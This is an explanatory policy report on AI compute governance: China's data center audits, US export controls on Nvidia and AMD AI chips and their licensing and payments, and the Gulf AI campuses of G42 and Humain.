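Everlyn and colleagues list the near absence of public protests as one reason China builds so quickly. TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* reports that Chinese villages welcome data centers. Some probably do, since a poor county may value the jobs and investment. But the lack of protests is weak evidence of consent where organizing one is dangerous, and China has no equivalent of New York's hearings or the November ballots to show whether residents approve.

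The Chinese government publishes national totals several times a year, more than the US government does, but it is much harder to learn who uses a given site or which chips it holds. Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. As in Texas, outsiders learn most from documents written for other purposes. Reuters, for example, used government procurement records to estimate that the state spent $3.4 billion on data centers in 2024.

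Auditors provide the main formal check on spending. In June 2026 the government told the national legislature's standing committee that agencies had corrected about 1.41 trillion yuan of problems from the previous audit and disciplined more than 3,690 people, according to GMT8 Press' *Audit Work Report* (2026). GMT8 Press' *2025 annual audit report released* (2026) reports that auditors also found officials had misused some money from long-term government bonds. Bloomberg's sources expect the same kind of bond to pay for the computing network, so that money could be misused too.

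These audits have consequences for officials, but the auditors are not independent of the people who set the policy. The official account of their national conference in January, *全国审计工作会议在北京召开* (2026), praises the party's "centralized and unified leadership" of auditing. The system works the same way in cities. In Shenzhen, the audit bureau reports its findings to the local legislature, and the city's party secretary leads meetings on how to fix the problems, according to the bureau's *深圳市2025年度绩效审计查出问题整改情况的报告* (2026). Auditors can report that a county spent its data center money on something else, but planners decide whether the county needed a data center.

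China's planners can correct mistakes faster than a court. Within about a year of the first reports of idle centers, Beijing had tightened its reviews and restricted local funding. It now wants to detect empty racks automatically, and in September the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). But this kind of correction depends on what the top leadership notices and cares about. It came after the provinces had spent the money, and Guizhou, which has one of the largest clusters, is still deep in debt.

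Criticism of waste is common and often blunt. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that local governments had rushed in blindly, and the NDRC itself concedes that problems with pricing, planning and scheduling remain unsolved. These critics ask how to use the network better. They do not debate whether to build at all or who should pay, as the public does in New York.

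## US controls on AI chip exports

China's computing network is short of advanced chips partly because the United States restricts who may buy them. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export leading American AI chips to China, and BIS's policy was to refuse. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. BIS approved almost 880,000 chips for Chinese companies within six months.

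Washington has since become stricter. In November 2026 BIS extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Congress may soon ban sales of newer chips.

### How a license works

An AI chip needs a license for China if its performance exceeds published limits. The rules also reach chips made abroad with American technology, including those from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

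TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The basic limit for data center chips is 4,800. The H200 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same, so a chipmaker can't get under a limit by quoting the speed at another precision.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Policy for sales to China |
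|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | license required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | presumption of denial |

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way. An application then goes through four steps.

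1. The exporter, usually the chip designer or a server maker, files it online and names the buyer, the final user and the quantity.
2. BIS passes it to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation.
3. If the departments disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that loses can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president.
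4. BIS refuses the license or grants it, often with conditions.

The conditions for the H200 and similar chips are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from January. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that sit just above AMD's MI325X. The exporter has to certify several things:

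- Sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The computing power shipped to China will be at most half of what American customers have received of the same chip.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed customers without permission.
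- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment, in the United States.

The laboratory test is the easiest of these to verify. The others depend on what the exporter knows and what the buyer tells it. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the certifications, but its officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data center in China.

### The 2022 controls and the Diffusion Rule

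The first controls, issued on October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). They applied to chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but were otherwise about as powerful as the A100 and H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

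BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for link speed. It also began to require licenses for exports to dozens more countries, and to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a low TPP and fast memory. Running a trained model, known as inference, often depends more on memory than on processing speed, so the H20 was better at inference than its TPP suggested.

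In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security requirements.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
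| First | the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | almost unrestricted |
| Second | most other countries, including India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | a national quota through 2027, with more for approved operators |
| Third | China, Russia and about 20 others, most of them under a US arms embargo | presumption of denial |

The basic quota for a second-tier country was a TPP of 790 million, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 each. That is 3 to 4 percent of the computing power of a 1 GW campus with current-generation chips. American cloud companies could get general approval to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some of the most powerful models, which no earlier US rule had done.

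Most of the requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Chip companies and several partner governments had objected to the quotas. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty about which parts were still valid.

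### The H20, the H200 and the payments

Trump's policy on chip exports to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a license to export its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured the company that it could resume shipments. In August Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they had designed for China.

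Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

On December 8, 2025, Trump offered China the much faster H200, subject to a 25 percent payment. The same day, prosecutors unsealed a case about the smuggling of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s (Introl, *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*). Trump said the policy would support American jobs and "benefit American taxpayers" (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). When BIS published the rule in January, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

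The numbers became public on November 19, 2026, when a House committee released the license records.

| Stage | Chips for China |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved in that period | 879,868 |
| Shipped by May 11 | apparently none; the records read "approved, not shipped" |
| Sold in Nvidia's latest quarter | $2.4 billion worth, or about 90,000 at an assumed $27,000 each |

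Beijing was the main reason for the gap between approvals and sales, because for most of 2026 a chip needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and China's was harder to get. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China allowed the first deliveries in August, under import licenses it granted one at a time, and most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

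### The rules in December 2026

A new BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is now the main control on AI chips outside China. The January rule still governs sales to China.

A data center anywhere in the world needs a license if it uses controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s at a TPP of 15,800 each, or around 330 Blackwell chips. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

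The rule also removes most of the Diffusion Rule and restores the older license requirement for dozens of countries, including the Gulf states. It extends that requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there could end up in China. Buyers in those five countries are exempt if they are headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must report the sales.

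The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the document's claims about the legality of earlier data center deals contestable. In May, BIS had already reminded exporters that Chinese companies need licenses for chips they buy through offices abroad, and stated that this requirement still applied despite the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, traces the requirement to November 2023.

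China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Congress has also been moving to tighten chip controls. In November, news reports alleged that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Huang resigned but has since returned. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) reported that legislators might add three chip measures to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia announced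 larger compliance programs in the week that Huang was due to testify (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

BIS already presumes denial of export licenses for Blackwell chips, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop a president from reversing that policy without Congress, as Trump did with the H200. Congress had not passed the defense bill by December 5, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

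### Exports as a strategy

The Diffusion Rule rationed American chips abroad, whereas the Trump administration wants to sell more of them to countries it trusts. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department works with other agencies to choose priority packages, and the chosen groups can get diplomatic help and federal loans or guarantees. These groups still need export licenses, like those BIS granted for G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

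A country that buys the whole package will find it hard to switch suppliers later, which is much of the appeal for the US government. This dependence also means the US could pressure the country by withholding licenses for spare parts or new chips.

The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 applies similar thinking to the supply chain. The United States signed it with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Later members include Qatar and the UAE, which joined in January 2026, and India, which joined in February. Members promise to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern" and invest together across the supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and models. The declaration is not legally binding and does not exempt members from export controls. Singapore was on BIS's list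 of diversion risks less than a year after signing.

American officials defend the H200 sales in similar terms. Kessler said in January that selling the chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security). The January rule cites the need to maintain American technological superiority, which had also been the reason for refusing such sales.

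### Whether denial slows China

Those who want to deny China AI chips point out that AI computing power has military uses and that China has too little of it. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The figure is correct for approvals. Tencent was approved for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, together 31 percent of the total, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The list also doesn't ban exports by itself. The January rule excludes "military end users", a separate legal category, so a listed company can still get a license.

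Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said the approvals were "not that many" and called the H200 shipments a rounding error relative to the market. They were small for Nvidia, since $2.4 billion was 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue that Xinhua reported. But 880,000 chips would have increased China's AI computing capacity in June by 40 percent, because they provide about 870 EFLOPS at the H100's 16-bit speed.

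Supporters of exports argue that foreign buyers who can't get American chips will make their own, so a ban costs American companies money and gives Huawei a protected market. Customers who keep buying from Nvidia also keep writing software for its chips, and have less reason to help a Chinese rival fix its problems.

China's behavior in 2026 counts against this argument. Beijing held back imports of the H200 even though Washington had offered it, while requiring state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips. China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips also began before the controls. The government set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014.

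The case for selling H200s to China depends largely on how many AI chips China can make itself. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* estimates that the January policy would let China buy 900,000 H200-equivalents, twice its domestic production for 2026. The production estimate looks too low, because Huawei alone shipped chips with the combined computing power of up to about 650,000 H100s in 2025. But as long as Huawei can't get much more factory capacity or memory, an H200 sold in China mostly adds to the country's computing power and takes little business from Chinese chipmakers. The case for selling will get stronger if Chinese factories catch up and have to compete for buyers.

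A ban could still help Chinese chipmakers in the long run, because it forces developers to adapt their software to domestic chips. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia's chips suggests that this is slow and difficult. Companies had asked for permission to export 3.4 million chips to China, worth about $92 billion at $27,000 each. Applicants may have exaggerated, as data center developers do when they request grid connections, but Chinese buyers evidently don't consider domestic chips good enough yet.

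That sum is also the best evidence of lost sales, although it overstates Nvidia's loss. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related production lines, so while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers much of what it can't sell to China. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year when it sold few data center chips to mainland China.

Smuggling weakens the controls considerably. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 is about seven times what Nvidia seems to have sold legally in its latest quarter. The controls still slow down users of smuggled chips, which cost more, come without support from the maker and are hard to assemble into one large cluster. A legal sale at least leaves a record of the buyer, as supporters of selling can point out, but that buyer may be a front for smugglers. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion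 as "low", yet according to the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, Nvidia's applications named two firms that he suspects of being fronts, Maginfra and New Matrix. The New York Times found that both had empty offices. Neither firm answered CNBC's questions, and it is unclear whether BIS approved any sale involving them.

Renting chips from Western cloud companies was another large gap in the controls. The November rule should reduce it but still allows work below the threshold. With 760 H200s, a company could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in about five months. It could also rent smaller numbers of chips from many separate providers. Those would be enough to serve customers but too scattered to train a leading model, so a threshold for linked chips makes sense if the purpose is to slow the training of frontier models.

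This evidence suggests that the controls have limited China's computing power but have not stopped its developers from staying within months of the leading American models. If smuggling, renting abroad and domestic production had made up for the missing chips, the cost of renting H100s around Beijing would probably not have jumped this year.

### Secret licenses

By law, BIS must keep license applications and decisions confidential unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. An application can reveal prices, customers and product plans, so companies have a legitimate reason to want secrecy. A congressional committee with authority over export controls can request the records, but its members may not publish them unless the full committee decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest.

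The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on November 19 to release the AI chip license records, six months after the last approvals in them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 export control law. Until then, the public did not know that Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 chips, so nobody outside the licensing process could have objected in time. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Bureau of Industry and Security "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

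BIS replied that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals and that several agencies take part in decisions, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia said the reviews took more than half a year and came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS approved only about one chip in four, which partly supports these statements. But the approved total is close to Introl's estimate of the most the policy would allow, so the volume limit may have had little effect. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

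The public has little say in the rules. The 2018 law exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first, and rules out most ordinary lawsuits against the agency. The January rule took effect without a comment period. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, two months after it took effect. It is unclear who was responsible for the November rule, because BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release.

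A law from August 2025 requires a yearly report to Congress on license applications involving certain blacklisted companies. The report helps with the companies it covers, but Congress may receive it long after the chips have arrived.

### A payment for permission

The Constitution bars Congress from taxing exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The 2018 export control law also forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a license application. Demanding 15 or 25 percent of a sale in return for a license appears to violate both.

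For the H200, the government chose to collect the money as an import tariff. JD Supra links the January rule to a tariff action under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president tax imports for national security reasons.

1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. The January rule allows case-by-case licenses only for exports from the United States, after tests by an American laboratory, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the country first.
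3. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive.
4. After the tests, the chips go on to China.

Sending the chips through an American laboratory therefore allows them to be checked and makes them taxable. The administration can argue that import tariffs are plainly legal and that nobody forces a company to sell to China. Critics can answer that the tariff exempts chips for American data centers and many other domestic uses, so in practice it falls largely on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax as applied to exports because the charge did not fairly match the services that exporters received, and a 25 percent tariff is far more than a laboratory test costs.

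The companies that paid have the clearest right to sue, but they also need BIS to approve their next application. The public's objection is that the payment gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on national security alone. If China had received all 880,000 approved chips at $27,000 each, the government would have collected almost $6 billion.

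## The UAE–US AI Campus and Saudi Arabia's Humain

The UAE–US AI Campus is a planned group of data centers in Abu Dhabi with a target of 5 GW, about four times the power of the Abilene site. President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled it on May 15, 2025, two days after the Trump administration dropped chip quotas that hindered the project. G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Mohamed's brother, who is also the UAE's national security adviser, is building the campus. In the same week, Saudi Arabia launched its own state AI company, Humain, which now plans more than 6 GW by 2034.

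G42 finished the buildings for the campus's first 200 MW in December 2026. Since July it has been able to buy advanced American chips without a license. Investors tied to the UAE's national security adviser have bought almost half of a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the Trump family, and Democrats in Congress want to know whether that purchase is connected to G42's access to chips.

### The bargain of May 2025

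Under the main public terms, published in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus on 10 square miles of land and runs it with American companies. The first phase is a 1 GW cluster, which OpenAI and its partners named Stargate UAE a week after the unveiling. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). At that point the partners had settled only the first 200 MW.

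The public knows other parts of the bargain only from the press.

| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| 5 GW campus, starting with 1 GW | Commerce Department announcement |
| Computing power only for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, with identity checks on customers | Commerce Department announcement |
| Emirati investment in US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | White House fact sheet |
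| Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | press reports |
| An end to the UAE's AI ties with China | press reports |

Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported the chip allowance in May 2025, and later accounts such as Crypto News Australia's *UAE-Backed Fund Bought 49% of Trump-Linked Crypto Firm* repeat the total. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 500,000 chips need 1 GW, so the allowance would fill the campus in five years. A year's supply of Blackwell chips would have about 23 times the processing performance that the Diffusion Rule's basic quota allowed the UAE through 2027. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase, because the old rule let approved American operators bring in more than the quota.

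Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari (2026) report in *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American sites in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology. "AI ties" could mean anything from Huawei servers to a Chinese customer's cloud account, and without a published definition outsiders can't tell whether the UAE has kept its promise.

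Matching the campus's 5 GW with data centers in the United States would cost about $190 billion, based on Epoch AI's projection of $37.9 billion for the 1 GW Stargate UAE. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm that was one of Stargate's four founding shareholders, reportedly put $7 billion into the American program. Under the White House's wording, the UAE can count data centers it finances with loans and has no deadline.

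### What each side wanted

American developers need electricity, money and permission to build, and a handful of officials in Abu Dhabi can provide all three. The campus is to run on nuclear, solar and gas power. At full size, its electricity demand could equal a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The government can tell its state-owned utilities to supply that power.

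The Commerce Department also praised the location because nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. Cheap power and fast approval were probably more important, since a few milliseconds of delay matter little to chatbot users.

Computing could become a source of income for the UAE as the world buys less oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). At the rate in the Carnegie model, 5 GW running at full capacity would bring in almost $120 billion a year. Exports of 3 million barrels of oil a day at $70 a barrel bring in about $77 billion a year. But oil is cheap to pump in Abu Dhabi, while a data center needs expensive new chips every few years. G42 also earns only rent when an American company owns the chips.

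MGX, whose investments include OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the UAE a way to profit from AI even if the campus underperforms. It has raised $49 billion for an AI fund and aims to manage over $100 billion, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

The Gulf rulers depend on American weapons and protection, and an American president is more likely to defend a country where Microsoft and OpenAI have billions of dollars of equipment. Washington wants Gulf customers to build on Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy".

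### From licensed to license-free chips

The first large approvals took six months. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't list them. BIS was to monitor compliance. In May 2026 the UAE said the first chips had arrived, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

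The 35,000 chips for G42 are only 7 percent of the UAE's reported yearly allowance and would fill about a third of the first 200 MW. American companies could bring in the rest under their own licenses.

BIS then removed the license requirement for many buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 10, moved the UAE into the group of countries that Washington gives some of the easiest access to sensitive goods. The rule cites the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran. Its benefits for AI chips depend on the buyer.

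| Buyer in the UAE | Needs a license for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | no |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | no, until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | no |
| MGX | yes, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and everyone else | yes, unless BIS adds them to the list |

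The rule sets no maximum number of chips for buyers on the list, so the reported allowance of 500,000 may no longer matter much. To stay on the list, G42 and Core42 must either become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. The rule doesn't define how an Emirati company would qualify as a US company.

G42 executives have held early talks with US companies about selling a majority stake, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that such companies keep access to chips by taking outside capital and possibly an American majority owner. If G42 sells, a deal that began as an alliance between two states will have moved control of the UAE's main AI company abroad. Sheikh Tahnoun could keep considerable influence as a large minority shareholder, a landlord and the official responsible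 for national security.

### The first 200 megawatts

Crews began to clear the site in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's timeline. In October, G42 said it expected to finish the first 200 MW during 2026 and the whole 1 GW cluster in three years, as The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the first phase was still due to be operating by the end of the year.

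That deadline will be tight. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds the data centers, has completed two buildings and is now commissioning them, which means testing the power, cooling and computers under load before customers rely on them. Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100 MW data center in Ajman, a smaller emirate, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Epoch AI estimates that the Ajman project is more than a year late.

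Finishing two buildings in 18 months is quick, especially during a war, but not much quicker than construction in Texas. Abilene had 200 MW running 23 months after crews first cleared the land, while the Abu Dhabi buildings were not yet in service at 18 months. The UAE's speed advantage may be larger in the years before construction, when American developers are waiting for power and permits.

Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings will cost $7.6 billion and hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, about 1.5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. It expects the full 1 GW around January 2028 if the next eight buildings are built in parallel. Khazna is only now bringing in workers and equipment for the next phase. The other 4 GW is even less certain because Iran's attacks have led officials to reconsider the single campus.

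### Humain

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), which manages about $900 billion of state wealth, set up Humain in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's day-to-day ruler, chairs both. Humain plans 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, according to Hancock. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives a target of 3 GW by 2030. Humain may have raised its target between September and November, or it may measure capacity in more than one way. Saudi Arabia's data centers, including Humain's, had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026.

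Money is a bigger problem for Humain than for G42, because the PIF has told its companies to rely less on state funds. Humain has several sources of capital in place or in preparation:

- Aramco, the state oil company, has bought 49 percent of Humain and the PIF keeps 51 percent, in a deal that brings SR9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) for future investment.
- The National Infrastructure Fund, also state-owned, agreed in November to lend up to $667 million.
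- Humain hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors.
- Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029.

Without the listing, these come to $5.8 billion. If Humain's sites cost as much per megawatt as Epoch AI expects for the first buildings in Abu Dhabi, 1.9 GW would cost about $72 billion, twelve times that $5.8 billion. Humain would pay considerably less if customers brought their own chips.

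The infrastructure fund's loans show that Humain expects grid connections to hold it up. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks the loans down into $293 million for chips with a load of about 25 MW and $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW. At Abilene's prices, the computing equipment for 25 MW costs around $750 million, so the first loan pays for well under half of it. Building the grid first makes sense if connections are the slowest part, as they are in the United States. If customers don't come, the Saudi state will own power lines to an empty site, much as Chinese provinces ended up with empty server halls.

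Humain has attracted some customers and has agreements with xAI, Amazon Web Services, Adobe and Cisco. In October 2026 it expanded its deal with Nvidia by up to 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the expansion at about 27,000 GPUs, with the first due by the end of the year. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

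Amin is also using Humain's money to attract customers. A planned venture fund of $10 billion or more will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or employ people in the country. The fund could bring Saudi Arabia business it would not otherwise get. It also makes demand harder to judge, because a startup that buys computing time with Humain's investment may stop when the money runs out.

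Every large step still needs Washington's approval. At Humain's ratio of about 3 kilowatts per GPU, 1.9 GW requires roughly 600,000 chips, but the November 2025 license covered 35,000. Saudi Arabia does not have the status that the UAE received in July. Hancock's sources think Humain wants outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

Qatar started later, when its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Qai, in December 2025. Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for data centers in Qatar and abroad. Qatar has vast gas reserves for power and joined Pax Silica in January 2026, but the American approvals of November 2025 covered only the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

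### Whether the chips could end up serving China

The oldest objection to G42 is its ties to China. In January 2024 the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company's links to Huawei and other Chinese firms. G42 denied ties to the Chinese government, said it was removing Chinese equipment and sold its shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, under security assurances backed by the US and UAE governments.

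The remaining risks are that someone ships chips to China or that a Chinese company uses them where they are. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that shipping would be easy to detect because a rack of the newest chips weighs about two tons and an inspector can count the racks. His argument is good when applied to a single campus with an American operator, but weaker for chips spread among government agencies and smaller sites. BIS has export control officers in the UAE but has not published how many racks they have counted.

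Remote use is harder to spot. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics fear Emirati computing power could end up rented to Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, addresses this by requiring data centers abroad to check whether a customer has direct or indirect Chinese owners. The rule's threshold equals about 330 Blackwell chips, or a third of one percent of what the first two buildings can hold. An operator would need good records to notice that a customer of that size was a front.

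The July rule removed one of the safeguards, BIS's ability to attach conditions to each sale to a buyer on the list. The general bans on military and weapons uses by China and other restricted countries still apply. BIS can also take a company off the list, which is a serious threat to a business that depends on new chips. The threat works only if BIS finds out about a violation and the administration is willing to offend an ally over it.

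### Dependence, surveillance and labor

When chips are scarce, sending them to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for data centers in the United States. Supporters reply that American companies control most of the campus's capacity and that the UAE has promised to pay for an equal amount in the United States. American control is reassuring in the short run, because the campus's initial 200 MW is tiny next to the 56 GW of data centers expected in the United States at the end of 2026. But if OpenAI relied on several gigawatts at a finished campus, the Emirati government could raise prices, restrict power or demand access to data, and moving the work elsewhere would take years. The US government could respond by withholding new chips, which would hurt both sides.

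Surveillance is a more immediate concern for people who live in the UAE, where the government has imprisoned critics for what they wrote online. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a spying tool. The Associated Press found that G42 was the app's registered shareholder. ToTok's co-creator denied that it spied on anyone.

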